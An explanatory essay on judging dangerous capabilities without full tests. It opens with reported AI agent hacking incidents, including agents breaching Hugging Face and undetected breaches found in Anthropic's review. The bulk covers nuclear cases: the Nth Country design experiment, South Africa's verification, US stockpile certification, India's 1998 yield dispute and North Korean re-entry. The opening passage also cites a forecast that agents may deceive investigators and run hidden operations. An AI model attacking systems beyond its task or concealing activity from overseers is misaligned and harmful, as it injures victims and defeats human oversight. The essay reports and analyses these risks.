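People hear about attacks mainly when they succeed. A company that repels an automated intruder may never learn whether an AI system was behind it, and if it does, it has little reason to announce the failed attack. This makes AI attackers look more reliable than they are. But successful attacks can also go unnoticed, as Anthropic's review showed, so there may be more incidents than we know about. Each AI company sees only how its own models are used, and none can monitor a model that an attacker has downloaded.

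A single success is weak evidence of reliability, even if it wasn't cherry-picked. By the 95% standard used earlier for zero successes, one success in one attempt rules out only true success rates below 5%. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face don't count as 700 independent attempts, because they shared their discoveries. The espionage campaign had roughly 30 targets, and the group succeeded against "a handful" of them, or 10 to 17% if that means three to five. But people and AI achieved that rate together, and Anthropic may have missed some intrusions.

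In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and eventually broke into one. Even if each target had only a 1 in 9,000 chance of being open to attack, a search of that size would find at least one open target about 63% of the time. The incident is therefore very weak evidence about whether the model could break into a particular bank or power company. It is better evidence of what the model could do for a criminal who would accept any victim.

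### Waiting for real incidents

Since tests omit so much, one could instead judge AI hacking by what attackers do with it. CSIS took roughly this view in its article, written after the Mythos announcement but before the July disclosures. It called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational", pointed to the gap between laboratory results and attackers' practice, and urged policymakers not to plan around speculative worst cases. In most of the attacks it reviewed, people used AI to do familiar things faster.

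The July disclosures don't refute what CSIS said about criminals and spies, because the agents were in tests run by their developers. They do show that a lack of known incidents can be unreliable evidence that models can't attack real organisations by themselves. The earliest breach in Anthropic's review dates from April, but Anthropic didn't discover it until it went looking in July.

Relying on incidents also means that somebody has to be harmed before the evidence counts. The harm to Hugging Face was fairly minor, and OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". Cotra doubts that another warning this clear will come in time, because later agents might try to deceive human investigators as well as an automated scorer. She expects leading models will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within six months. One incident can't establish how fast such abilities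 are growing, but her point about concealment doesn't depend on that forecast.

The case for waiting is strongest where early incidents are likely to be small, visible and reversible. Hugging Face, for example, could rebuild its servers and replace its credentials. The case is much weaker in biology, because nobody can recall a pathogen that has started to spread. Even in hacking, waiting for incidents makes sense only if companies search for them. Anthropic found all three of its breaches within two days of starting to look.

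## Nuclear weapons accepted as working without a nuclear test

Governments have sometimes relied on a type of nuclear weapon that had never been exploded. The uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 was the first of its type to go off. The test in the New Mexico desert three weeks earlier had used a plutonium bomb, which worked differently. The Los Alamos scientists who designed both bombs thought the plutonium bomb too uncertain to use untested, because it relied on a new and difficult technique. The uranium bomb used more familiar technology, and they could test its parts without a nuclear explosion. They also had little enriched uranium to spare for a full test.

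The stakes were similar for both bombs, and largely the same people judged them. They wanted a full test of only one because partial tests had left much less doubt about the other.

### Three physicists and the public literature

By early 1964 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American officials worried about who would be next, a concern they called the "Nth country problem". The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran an experiment to find out whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from public sources (Frank, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, 1967).

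David Dobson and David Pipkorn began work part-time in May 1964. Robert Selden joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. All three had recent doctorates in subjects such as solid-state physics and liquid helium, but little or no training in the fields a weapon designer needs most. Their task was to design an explosive with a "militarily significant yield". The laboratory's only explanation of that phrase was that a few such weapons should noticeably affect a small nation's foreign relations.

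Under the rules described in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), the physicists could use anything in the open literature. They could also ask laboratory staff to run calculations and experiments that used only public techniques. All questions and answers had to be in writing, so that nobody could give away a secret through a facial expression. The staff answered only what the physicists asked and did not volunteer that an approach was wrong.

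The rules slowed the physicists down, because they could never defend their ideas in front of experienced colleagues. They also put off some requests for fear of looking foolish. But they had an advantage in that senior staff at one of the world's best weapons laboratories ran their calculations and experiments. A small country's own technicians would probably have made more mistakes.

The physicists had a first complete design by December 1965 and submitted the final one a year later. The project took about three person-years, almost half of it spent writing reports. Three person-years is not a lower limit, because they could have finished designing a uranium bomb of the Hiroshima type much sooner. They chose the plutonium type partly because it was a more interesting problem, and two Livermore physicists who reviewed the work remarked that a government in a hurry might choose differently.

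In the hypothetical "test" of April 1967, Livermore's staff told the physicists to assume that the device had exploded and gave them results. Dobson later recalled Frank, a veteran weapon designer, telling him that it "would have made a pretty impressive bang", roughly the size of the Hiroshima explosion. A State Department announcement called it a workable design. Nobody had built the device, but the people who judged it worked at a laboratory with long experience of real explosions, so they could compare the design with weapons that had worked.

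Outsiders can see that experts accepted the design, but can't repeat the comparison or check their reasons. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents, published the surviving records after the Department of Energy had removed most details of the design, the list of public sources, and the conclusions about whether the design was practicable. The Archive has appealed against some of these cuts, but agrees that design information deserves special protection.

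The three physicists themselves considered their final design credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. (India's hydrogen bomb would later be disputed even after a test.) They cautioned that they understood hydrogen bombs about as well as they had understood ordinary atomic bombs early in the experiment, so further study might have changed their minds.

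### What the experiment left out

A country that wants a nuclear weapon first has to obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The experiment assumed the country had already done so. It also excluded engineering and manufacture, and ignored any treaties the country might be breaking. The physicists wrote that judging how hard it would be for a real country to become a nuclear power was outside the scope of their work.

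Another Livermore employee estimated some of the missing costs. A reactor and its associated plants would cost about $60 million, and running them would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year. Making the plutonium was the major expense. These figures are also estimates on paper, and they leave out the chance that a new reactor or factory doesn't work properly. The design also left a gap in delivery, because the device would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck but was too big for a missile.

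The experiment also shows little about organization. Three people can settle a disagreement by talking, but a weapons programme has to coordinate hundreds of specialists, many of whom depend on skills that nobody has written down. Frank made a related point in his later briefings. Many people after the Second World War had believed that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper, but he thought most technical people would consider the understanding much harder to pass on than the blueprints.

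The choice of participants also limits how far the result generalizes. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not. Livermore selected its staff strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

The experiment supports the claim that a very small group of able physicists could produce a credible design without secret information. This mattered because it meant that keeping designs secret would not by itself stop a determined state. The experiment doesn't show that a small country could have a bomb in three years. Selden said decades later that a terrorist group could build one if it had technical skill and a lot of resources. He was unusually well qualified to say so, but his experiment had tested only technical skill.

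### South Africa's weapons and its records

South Africa built nuclear weapons but is not known to have tested one. An American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans in September 1979, which some analysts attribute to a secret nuclear test, though more often an Israeli test than a South African one. South Africa dismantled its weapons before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and President F. W. de Klerk revealed their existence only in March 1993.

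*Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), a later account by inspectors, gives the number of devices as seven, all of the same general type as the Hiroshima bomb. *South Africa* (2023), an archived note written while inspectors were still in the country, gives six. The usual explanation is that South Africa never finished the seventh. Because Hiroshima had shown that this type of weapon could work, South Africa's engineers had to establish only that they had built it correctly and had the right material. That was still demanding, but tests of the separate parts provided relevant evidence.

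Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, arrived in South Africa before de Klerk's announcement. South Africa had signed an inspection agreement in September 1991 and declared its nuclear facilities and material. According to an account from Harvard's Belfer Center, the IAEA's member states asked the agency to check that the declaration was complete. The agency submitted its *Report on the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations* in 1992.

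A country's declaration of its nuclear material can be correct without being complete. This distinction also comes up in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recorded discussions from an American national laboratory. Inspectors can check that a declaration is correct by measuring the material in the stores. To check that it is complete, they have to look for material nobody has shown them, so they work out how much the country could have made and compare that with what it declared.

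Suppose a plant's records show that it produced 1,000 units of enriched uranium, and the country declares 960 units in storage and 30 in waste. Ten units are missing. Waste is hard to measure, so if the figure for waste could be wrong by 20 units, the gap may mean nothing. That is reassuring if a weapon needs 200 units. If it needs 15, the accounts can't rule out a hidden weapon however carefully the inspectors do the sums. (All these numbers are invented.)

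In South Africa this work took months. von Baeckmann and colleagues compared the declaration with operating records and accounts from the time, and analysed the type and quantity of the material. They needed South Africa's help to enter closed facilities and find old records. A dishonest government could have forged the paperwork, but it would have had to make years of entries agree with one another and with the physical material. The method is much weaker against a government that refuses access.

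After the announcement, the agency added nuclear weapons experts to the team and extended the team's task to the former weapons programme. South Africa invited the inspectors to every site connected with the programme, as the Swedish research institute SIPRI recounts in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023). By its own account, South Africa had already destroyed the weapon components, drawings and software. Destroying them was desirable for disarmament, but it also removed evidence. The inspectors found no sign that South Africa had kept back weapons or material.

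For disarmament, it was safer to assume that the devices would have exploded and to concentrate on whether all the material was accounted for, so the inspectors never had to establish that they would have. A general who planned to use the weapons would have needed much better evidence that they worked.

### Certifying an arsenal without explosions

The United States wants assurance every year that its nuclear weapons will work if used and will not go off by accident. During the Cold War it carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*. It has observed a moratorium on explosive tests since 1992.

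GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office, describes what has replaced nuclear tests. Specialists examine the weapons for signs of ageing and replace parts that wear out. They also run several kinds of experiment, each of which leaves out a different part of a nuclear test. One kind subjects a substitute metal to realistic shock and pressure. Another uses real plutonium but stops short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Others use equipment such as large lasers to reproduce the extreme temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion in a laboratory. Computer models link these results to data from the old nuclear tests.

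The experiments leave out different things, so together they can expose mistakes in the model that repeating any one of them might miss. No single experiment covers the whole explosion, so evidence about the whole has to come from the models and the 1,054 nuclear tests.

The directors of the three weapons laboratories must then each sign a yearly letter stating their conclusions about the weapons or parts they are responsible for. The head of Strategic Command, which commands US nuclear forces, also writes one. At Sandia, one of the three laboratories, three independent teams make their own assessments to catch anything the main assessment has missed (Sandia Lab News, 2025). The laboratory directors must also say whether the country needs to resume nuclear testing, which gives them a regular, formal opportunity to say that the partial evidence is no longer good enough.

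Some doubts can be answered without an explosion. For years, people worried that plutonium would deteriorate with age and spoil the weapons. In 2026 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, completed a new study of the question. According to NukeWatch's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study*, the key finding is that ageing is not affecting existing weapons. NukeWatch is a campaign group that opposes building new weapons, so it has an interest in this result, but JASON is independent of NukeWatch.

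### Margins and uncertainties

In 2001 the laboratories began using a common method, *quantification of margins and uncertainties*, to express their confidence. According to GAO, the agency in charge of the arsenal had endorsed it by 2006 as its main method of assessing and certifying weapons.

The method divides a weapon's operation into stages, each of which must reach some minimum for the weapon to work. The margin, M, is the difference between the performance that experts expect at a stage and the minimum it needs. The uncertainty, U, is how far those two estimates could be wrong in the unfavourable direction. The laboratories then look at the ratio M/U.

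Suppose a stage is expected to reach 120 on some scale and needs at least 100, so the margin M is 20. The real performance might be as much as 6 lower than expected, and the real minimum as much as 4 higher, so the uncertainty U is 6 + 4 = 10 and M/U = 2. Even if both estimates are off by the full amount, the stage reaches 114 when it needs 104. If ageing then lowers the expected performance by 8, M falls to 12 and the ratio to 1.2. The weapon should still work, but in the worst case the stage has only 2 points to spare.

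Confidence requires a ratio well above 1, not just above it, because U is only an estimate of the largest possible error. In the National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of a 2009 evaluation for the US National Academies, a committee of experts called the method "sound and valuable" and wanted the laboratories to use it more. The committee particularly valued the ratio for tracking one weapon over time, since a falling ratio can show when to replace a part.

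The committee also found that the laboratories had no accepted definition of U. In the example, suppose the 6 and the 4 are each one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The combined standard deviation is then √(6² + 4²) ≈ 7.2, and the stage would fail about 0.3% of the time. If the 6 and the 4 are each two standard deviations, the ratio is still 2, but the chance of failure is less than one in ten million. If extreme errors are more common than the bell curve allows, both figures are wrong.

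Combining the uncertainties of different stages is even harder. Adding uncertainties of 6 and 4 is cautious when the errors are independent, but may be exactly right when one mistake in a computer model causes both. A stage that barely passes can also give the next one a poor start. The committee thought the laboratories needed better ways to carry uncertainties from stage to stage, and it warned that an assessment requires more information than the ratios alone provide.

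### What the models may be missing

Its more serious reservation was that the models omitted some physical processes or represented them only crudely, and that there could be "unknown unknowns". The models also had four adjustable settings for physics that scientists didn't fully understand, and experts set them so that the results matched past nuclear tests. Because the match is partly a product of that adjustment, it is weaker evidence about a weapon that differs from the tested ones. A senior manager at Sandia told the National Research Council committee that quantifying uncertainty was at that point "a goal", not a reality. The laboratories have had more than fifteen years to improve since then, but no amount of computing can guarantee that the list of possible problems is complete.

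*Hypothesis Testing for Validation and Certification* (Scovel and Steinwart, 2018) shows mathematically how a good model can reduce the number of real tests needed. It splits a real system's performance into what a model predicts and the error in that prediction. If the error varies much less than the predictions do, evaluators can run the model many times and check it against reality only occasionally. For example, if the error varies a tenth as much, 10 real checks can support 100 runs of the model. But evaluators still need some real checks, and some basis for believing that the error varies so little.

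The model's predictions of a whole nuclear explosion can be checked only against tests from 1992 or earlier. Someone therefore has to judge whether its errors are as small for an ageing or altered weapon as they were for the weapons tested, which is why similarity to tested designs matters so much. The National Research Council committee concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if it was "close" enough to tested ones, and asked them to find ways of measuring closeness. Even without new designs, weapons in the arsenal can become less like the ones tested, since each repair may introduce a small change.

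Whether a new nuclear test would help depends on what kind of doubt remains. The committee imagined two arsenals in which any given weapon has a 90% chance of working. In the first, experts know that 90% of the weapons work. In the second, the weapons are practically identical, and experts think there is a 90% chance that all of them work and a 10% chance that none do. Using two weapons instead of one raises the chance of at least one success to 99% in the first arsenal, but leaves it at 90% in the second.

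A single successful test would remove the doubt about the second arsenal but add almost nothing to what experts know about the first. The reliability case for testing is therefore strongest if one fears that all weapons of a type share an overlooked flaw. American officials evidently don't fear this enough to ask for a test. ExchangeMonitor's *Wright* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said explosive testing was unnecessary, though he acknowledged that the president could order it for other reasons.

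President Donald Trump had already called in 2025 for tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discusses how unclear it was whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization* reports that a State Department official later defended preparations for explosive tests by pointing to suspected secret tests by China. That argument is about rivals and doesn't imply that American weapons might fail. Experts quoted in Losey's *Experts* (2025) expect other countries to respond with their own tests and catch up in knowledge. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that a Russian diplomat was still urging nuclear states to keep to their moratoria in November 2026.

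### Why so much could rest on partial evidence

Measurements of how uranium and plutonium behave were as valid in South Africa as in Livermore, and a calculation that fitted one explosion was a good guide to others like it. Nor does material change its behaviour because someone is testing it. The Nth Country physicists could therefore rely on other people's published measurements. Their doubts about the hydrogen bomb show that this approach stopped working where they didn't understand the physics well enough to trust a calculation.

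Experts could also check their judgement against past explosions. Livermore's reviewers would have had far less reason to be confident in the same design in 1944, before any nuclear explosion. A country could rely on other countries' tests, as South Africa did by choosing a familiar type of weapon. But past tests are less useful for judging a weapon that differs more from the ones tested.

The third advantage is that every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and producing either usually requires large plants and years of work. Outsiders can therefore learn a great deal about a country's capability from its material alone. Design work is a much less reliable sign, because three people in an office leave few traces.

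A country has *nuclear latency* if it has the expertise, facilities and material to build a nuclear weapon quickly but hasn't built one. Japan is a common example. Estimates of how close such a country is to a weapon often focus on the material. In February 2023 a senior US defence official said that Iran could produce enough material for one bomb in about 12 days. Turning that material into a usable bomb would have taken more time, and making one that fits on a missile would have taken longer still.

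A latent country, one that could build a nuclear weapon but hasn't, may not want to build one, since the plants that can make material for a weapon can also make fuel for power stations. Inspectors can count the material, but they need other evidence of whether the country has decided to use it in a weapon.

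## India's hydrogen bomb and North Korea's long-range missile

American laboratories can judge their own warheads from the designs and decades of test records. Outsiders judging another country's weapons rely mostly on what they can detect from a distance, so even a nuclear explosion can leave them in doubt. India exploded nuclear devices in May 1998 and announced that one was a hydrogen bomb, but many foreign seismologists, and later some senior Indian scientists, doubted that it had worked as claimed. As far as outsiders know, North Korea has never fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead. Yet since at least 2018, senior American officers have argued for assuming that it might be able to destroy an American city.

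### What India announced and what others measured

On 11 May 1998, India fired three devices together at Pokhran, a test site in the Rajasthan desert. It announced yields of 43 to 45 kilotons for a hydrogen bomb, 12 for an ordinary fission bomb and 0.2 for a small device, about 55 kilotons in all. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.) Two days later it announced two more small explosions, with a combined yield of 0.8 kilotons.

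In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion sets off a second stage that releases energy by fusion. A yield far below 43 kilotons would suggest that the second stage had failed or only partly burned. India would then have demonstrated only a fission bomb, as it had already done in 1974.

Distant instruments recorded the three explosions of 11 May as a single event, so outsiders could estimate only the total. Physics Today (1998) reported that scientists at American weapons laboratories put it at about 15 to 25 kilotons. An early analysis described in Physics World gave 30 to 60 kilotons, which fitted India's claim. Later estimates were lower. The Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated* reported that Terry Wallace, a seismologist at the University of Arizona, had concluded that the total was no more than 15 kilotons. Barker and colleagues estimated 9 to 16 kilotons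 in *Science*.

The international monitoring network did not detect India's announced explosions of 13 May. Physics World's *India and Pakistan lied about nuclear tests* (1998) reports that, according to Barker and colleagues, the explosions must have been 500 times smaller than the event of 11 May. That would make them about 30 tons, while India had claimed 800.

### From magnitude to kilotons

Seismologists measure the size of an underground explosion from the waves it sends through the Earth, and average the readings of many stations to get a magnitude. To convert this into a yield, they use a line fitted to explosions of known size:

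magnitude = a + b log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constant *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion. It depends on how well the surrounding rock picks up the energy of the blast and on how much of the waves' energy the deeper rock absorbs. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives published values of a = 3.87 and b = 0.86 for the American test site in Nevada, and a = 4.45 and b = 0.77 for the Soviet site in East Kazakhstan.

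The US Geological Survey put the event of 11 May at magnitude 5.2. The Nevada formula gives a yield of 10^((5.2 − 3.87)/0.86), or about 35 kilotons, while the Kazakhstan formula gives about 9 kilotons. To estimate the yield, analysts have to decide which of the two sites Pokhran resembles, or find a way to calibrate Pokhran itself.

Some American seismologists had made a serious mistake of this kind before. After the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit tests to 150 kilotons, they applied Nevada constants to Soviet explosions and estimated yields of 300 to 500 kilotons. Joint experiments later supported Soviet figures near 150. The two formulas give an error of similar size, since the Nevada formula would put a 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan at about 420 kilotons.

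### India's defence

Scientists at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC), which designed the devices, recalled this episode in their reply to the critics. *Update on the yield of May 11-13, 1998 Nuclear Detonations at Pokhran* (Sikka, Roy and colleagues, 1998) corrected the foreign estimates in two ways.

Sikka and colleagues argued that the American average magnitude of 5.2 was too low and that the true value was 5.39. The two larger devices were about a kilometre apart on an east–west line, so waves travelling north or south from them would arrive in step and reinforce each other, while waves travelling east or west would arrive out of step and partly cancel. Few of the stations in the American average lay to the north, where the waves would have been stronger.

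The other correction changed the constant. They rejected the assumption that Pokhran resembled Kazakhstan and calibrated the site from India's 1974 test at Pokhran, which gave a constant of about 4.05. The table shows how each correction affects the total yield, with b held at 0.77.

| | Constant 4.45 (Kazakhstan) | Constant 4.05 (BARC's value) |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 5.2 | 9 kilotons | 31 kilotons |
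| Magnitude 5.4 | 17 kilotons | 57 kilotons |

Changing the constant multiplies the estimated yield by 3.3, and changing the magnitude multiplies it by 1.8. Together, these changes turn an estimate that contradicts India's announcement into one that supports it.

Calibrating a site from an earlier explosion there is sound, but only if the yield of that explosion is right. BARC used the official figure of 12 to 13 kilotons. Sublette (2001), in *What Are the Real Yields of India's Test?*, notes that two former heads of India's Atomic Energy Commission had admitted that the 1974 yield was lower, and one of them, P. K. Iyengar, put it at 8 to 10 kilotons. Sublette also arrived at about 8 by comparing the crater with those of American tests. A yield of 8 kilotons raises the constant to about 4.2, and a magnitude of 5.2 then gives a total of about 20 kilotons for 1998.

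A comparison of the two Indian tests at stations that recorded both avoids the constant altogether, because it cancels out:

difference in magnitude = b log₁₀(1998 yield / 1974 yield)

In *The yields of the Indian nuclear tests of 1998*, Douglas and colleagues (2001) compared the seismic magnitudes of the 1974 and 1998 explosions at 12 stations. The 1998 magnitude was 0.37 higher on average, which makes that explosion about three times as large. They concluded that the 1998 total was at most about 40 kilotons if the 1974 yield was 13, and at most about 25 if it was 8. A separate estimate from waves that travel along the Earth's surface gave 15 to 20 kilotons. BARC had used the same kind of wave to get 58, but from magnitudes that Douglas and colleagues considered unreliable. They judged the true total to be closer to 20 kilotons than to 60.

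They also considered BARC's argument about waves cancelling out unjustified, but their own data offer it some support. In Sublette's listing of the 12 stations, the four closest to a north–south line show an average difference of 0.55, and the other eight average about 0.28. If only those four are reliable and the 1974 yield was 8 kilotons, the 1998 total was about 43 kilotons. Subtracting 12 for the fission bomb leaves about 31 for the hydrogen bomb. Sublette favours roughly this figure and thinks the second stage may have partly worked. But four stations are very few, and their individual readings would put the 1998 explosion anywhere from 3 to 9 times the size of the 1974 one.

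Even an exact yield would not have identified the type of bomb. Several experts told the Los Angeles Times that seismology can't identify it, and Ray Kidder, a former weapon designer at Livermore, said a hydrogen bomb could have produced the small yield Wallace had calculated. Sikka and colleagues make the same point with an American thermonuclear explosion of only 2.3 kilotons. This rebuts the objection that a small explosion can't have been a hydrogen bomb, but it does little to support India's claim that a hydrogen bomb had exploded with a yield of 43 to 45 kilotons.

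### The man who ran the instruments

In August 2009, K. Santhanam said publicly that the bomb's yield had been "much lower than what was claimed" (Arms Control Wonk, *India's H Bomb Revisited*, 2009). He had helped lead the 1998 tests for the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the military research body responsible for the instruments at the site. The next month, in *Pokhran-II thermonuclear test, a failure* (2009), Santhanam and Ashok Parthasarathi, a former government science adviser, wrote that the fusion stage had failed outright.

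Their evidence came from close to the explosion. The DRDO's sensors had recorded much lower readings than BARC predicted. A successful explosion of about 50 kilotons should have left a crater almost 70 metres across, but there was no crater, and the frame holding the winches over the shaft was still standing.

The missing crater is weaker evidence than it sounds. Sublette cites an account that places the hydrogen bomb more than 200 metres down, in granite, while the fission bomb was shallower and in softer rock. He calculates that a 43-kiloton explosion about 250 metres down might leave no crater. Santhanam and Parthasarathi also give the fission bomb a yield of 25 kilotons, twice what India had announced, and don't explain the difference.

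BARC drilled into the test site, measured radioactive material and estimated that the hydrogen bomb had yielded 50 kilotons, give or take 10. The estimate assumed that the material filled a cavity with a radius of 40 metres, but the drilling had reached only 32 metres from the centre. Sublette calculates that a radius of 32 metres would cut the estimate to about 32 kilotons. India also made a hydrodynamic measurement, another well-regarded way of finding a yield, but has not released the results.

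Both sides had reasons to prefer their own conclusion. BARC was defending its device. Santhanam argued that India needed more nuclear tests and so should not sign the treaty banning them. Iyengar, who thought the fusion fuel had burned only partly, also wanted testing to resume. Santhanam's testimony still deserves considerable weight because he had seen measurements that foreign seismologists had not. According to his article, the DRDO and BARC had already argued over these measurements at a meeting in late 1998. The national security adviser ended the meeting with a voice vote, which was a poor way to settle the question because most of the voters, who included the heads of the armed services, could not assess the measurements. The government stood by BARC.

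China's second thermonuclear test and Livermore's first both fell short, which makes a failure by India easier to believe. American intelligence analysts reportedly concluded that the second stage of India's device had not ignited as planned. The hydrogen bomb probably yielded less than India announced, but it is less clear whether the second stage failed completely or only in part. The explosion proved that India could set off a nuclear device, which nobody doubted, but it did not settle whether India had a working hydrogen bomb.

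### A missile judged part by part

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) carries a warhead into space and drops it on a target more than 5,500 kilometres away. The claim that North Korea can destroy an American city with one is true only if several things work. Acton (2018) examines each of them separately in *Assessing North Korea's Progress in Developing a Nuclear-armed ICBM*.

The evidence for the warhead is fairly strong. The last of North Korea's six known nuclear tests, in September 2017, probably exceeded 100 kilotons. Acton thinks it was probably thermonuclear, because a fission bomb of that size would need a lot of scarce material. As with India's test, seismic signals could not reveal the design. Acton thinks North Korea can probably fit a fission warhead on a missile, but he is less certain that it can fit a thermonuclear one.

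North Korea tested ICBMs three times in 2017, firing them almost straight up so that they came down in the sea near Japan. The physicist David Wright calculated how far each would have gone on a normal path. The last column of the table shows what unnamed American officials reportedly believed about the *re-entry vehicle*, the shell that protects the warhead from heat and stress as it falls back through the atmosphere.

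| Flight | Missile | Greatest height | Calculated normal range | Reported fate of the re-entry vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 July | Hwasong-14 | 2,802 km | 6,700 km | Survived to about 1 km above the sea |
| 28 July | Hwasong-14 | 3,725 km | 10,400 km | Broke up much higher |
| 28 November | Hwasong-15 | 4,475 km | 13,000 km | Broke up much higher |

A range of 10,400 kilometres covers most of the mainland United States, and 13,000 covers all of it. But if a missile flew without a dummy warhead of realistic weight, its range with a real warhead would be shorter. The flights are also weak evidence of reliability. By the 95% standard used earlier, three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and outsiders may not know of every failure.

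Accuracy matters less for this claim, because a missile that misses by a few miles can still threaten a large city. Acton expects North Korea's ICBMs to be at least as accurate as early American ones, which could miss by that much. There is almost no public evidence about the system that arms and detonates the warhead, though he regards it as a modest engineering problem. Most sceptics pointed instead to re-entry.

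### A light in the sky over Hokkaido

Shortly after midnight on 29 July 2017, a Japanese television station's weather camera filmed a glowing object falling towards the sea. Michael Elleman, a missile specialist, analysed the footage in 38 North's *Video Casts Doubt on North Korea's Ability to Field an ICBM* (2017). He saw the object shed glowing fragments and disappear at a height of 3 to 4 kilometres, before the hills could have blocked the camera's view. He concluded that the object, a North Korean missile's re-entry vehicle, had probably disintegrated and that North Korea had not yet mastered re-entry.

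Acton, Lewis and Wright (2018) reached a very different conclusion in *Video Analysis of the Reentry of North Korea's July 28, 2017 Missile Test*. They obtained the original recording and unpublished footage from a second camera, and used landmarks visible in daylight to work out where each camera was pointing. As a check, they estimated the height of a small island from the second camera's footage and were off by about 3%. A similar check of the first camera, using a bridge tower, gave a much larger error, so they relied mainly on the second.

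In their reconstruction, which Lewis published in full on his website, the object broke in two at a height of about 32 kilometres and disappeared at about 30, roughly ten times as high as Elleman had thought. It had also slowed down too quickly. How fast a falling object slows depends on its *ballistic coefficient*, its weight divided by its air resistance:

β = W / (C_d × A)

W is the weight, A is the area facing the airflow, and C_d is a number that depends on the shape. A heavy, pointed object has a high coefficient and keeps its speed until it reaches dense air. The object in the video had a coefficient of about 20 pounds per square foot. A re-entry vehicle falling nose first with even a light dummy warhead would have had a coefficient of at least 320.

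The object was therefore probably the missile's spent upper stage, perhaps with a light or empty re-entry vehicle still attached. North Korea may have left out the dummy warhead to make the missile fly higher and look more capable. If so, the test was not a fair trial of re-entry. A properly weighted vehicle may also have come down unseen behind cloud. Acton and his co-authors concluded that they could learn nothing from the video about the state of North Korea's re-entry technology.

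Even a real break-up would not have settled the question either, because the steep test path stressed the vehicle differently from a normal path. They calculated that the peak forces and heating rate on the July and November flights were more than twice those on a normal path. But the total heat absorbed would be about 20% higher on a normal path, because the descent takes longer. A vehicle could therefore fail on either path and survive the other. North Korea could also give the larger Hwasong-15 a thicker heat shield and accept a shorter range.

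The apparent break-up was therefore about as likely if North Korea had a working re-entry vehicle as if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, it should hardly change anyone's mind about whether the country had one, though none of this shows that it did. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reportedly took a similar view in 2017. According to TWZ's *ICBM Reentry Vehicle Capability Still Unproven By North Korea, U.S. Military Says*, the agency assessed that the July flight had failed to demonstrate re-entry, but that the vehicle would probably perform adequately on a normal path to the United States.

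### No country has failed at re-entry yet

Some analysts gave more weight to history than to the footage. An expert quoted in The National Interest's *North Korea's Last ICBM Test Leaves Us with a Big Question* said no country had ever successfully designed an ICBM and then been unable to manage re-entry. Joshua Pollack, another expert in the article, added that the Soviet Union had solved re-entry in the 1950s.

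The record provides some evidence, but it is short. Before North Korea, only the United States, the Soviet Union and China had clearly built ICBMs of their own. If these were a random sample, three successes out of three would still allow a failure rate as high as 63%. Adding France, whose submarine missiles have a similar range, and India, whose longest-range missile comes close, lowers that limit only to 45%. But the sample isn't random. Most of these countries were much richer than North Korea, and a country that had struggled with re-entry for years might never have been counted among those that "successfully designed an ICBM".

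The engineering supports the argument better than the count does. Acton considers re-entry a much smaller challenge than the warhead and the missile, which North Korea had largely mastered. North Korea can also test materials on the ground, and it starts with knowledge that nobody had in the 1950s. The historical record is therefore good evidence that re-entry would not stop North Korea for long, but poor evidence that North Korea had solved the problem by a particular date, because other countries' eventual success doesn't show how long they took.

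### Firing a live warhead

The most convincing demonstration would be to fire a missile with a live warhead and detonate the warhead at the end of the flight. The United States did this in May 1962 in the Frigate Bird test. The submarine *Ethan Allen* launched a Polaris missile, and its warhead exploded over the Pacific near Christmas Island. In October 1966, China fired a missile with a live warhead across its territory to its test site at Lop Nur, in the country's far west.

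Critics had doubted that a missile and warhead that worked separately would work together, and each test showed that they could. But each was only a single trial, and both missiles flew well short of intercontinental range, so their warheads re-entered the atmosphere more slowly than an ICBM's would.

States have seldom repeated such tests because a stray missile could deliver a nuclear explosion to the wrong place, and another country might mistake the launch for an attack. An explosion in the air can also spread radioactive fallout across borders. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, and China's last atmospheric test was in 1980. A government can learn most of what it needs by flying the missile with a dummy warhead and exploding a real one underground.

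In September 2017, North Korea hinted that it might explode a bomb over the Pacific. Analysts nicknamed the idea "Juche Bird", after the country's official ideology and the American test. Acton reads the threat as a sign that North Korea doubted whether Washington believed its missile worked. Vipin Narang, a political scientist, told The National Interest that only such a test could prove the warhead would survive re-entry, and that he would rather take North Korea's word for it than see the test happen.

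### What American officials say now

American officials have long been cautious about the danger even when they doubted the evidence. In January 2018 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking US military officer, said that North Korea had not demonstrated every component of an ICBM, but that the United States "has to place the bet" that it might have them. That same month CIA director Mike Pompeo spoke of a capability a "handful of months" away.

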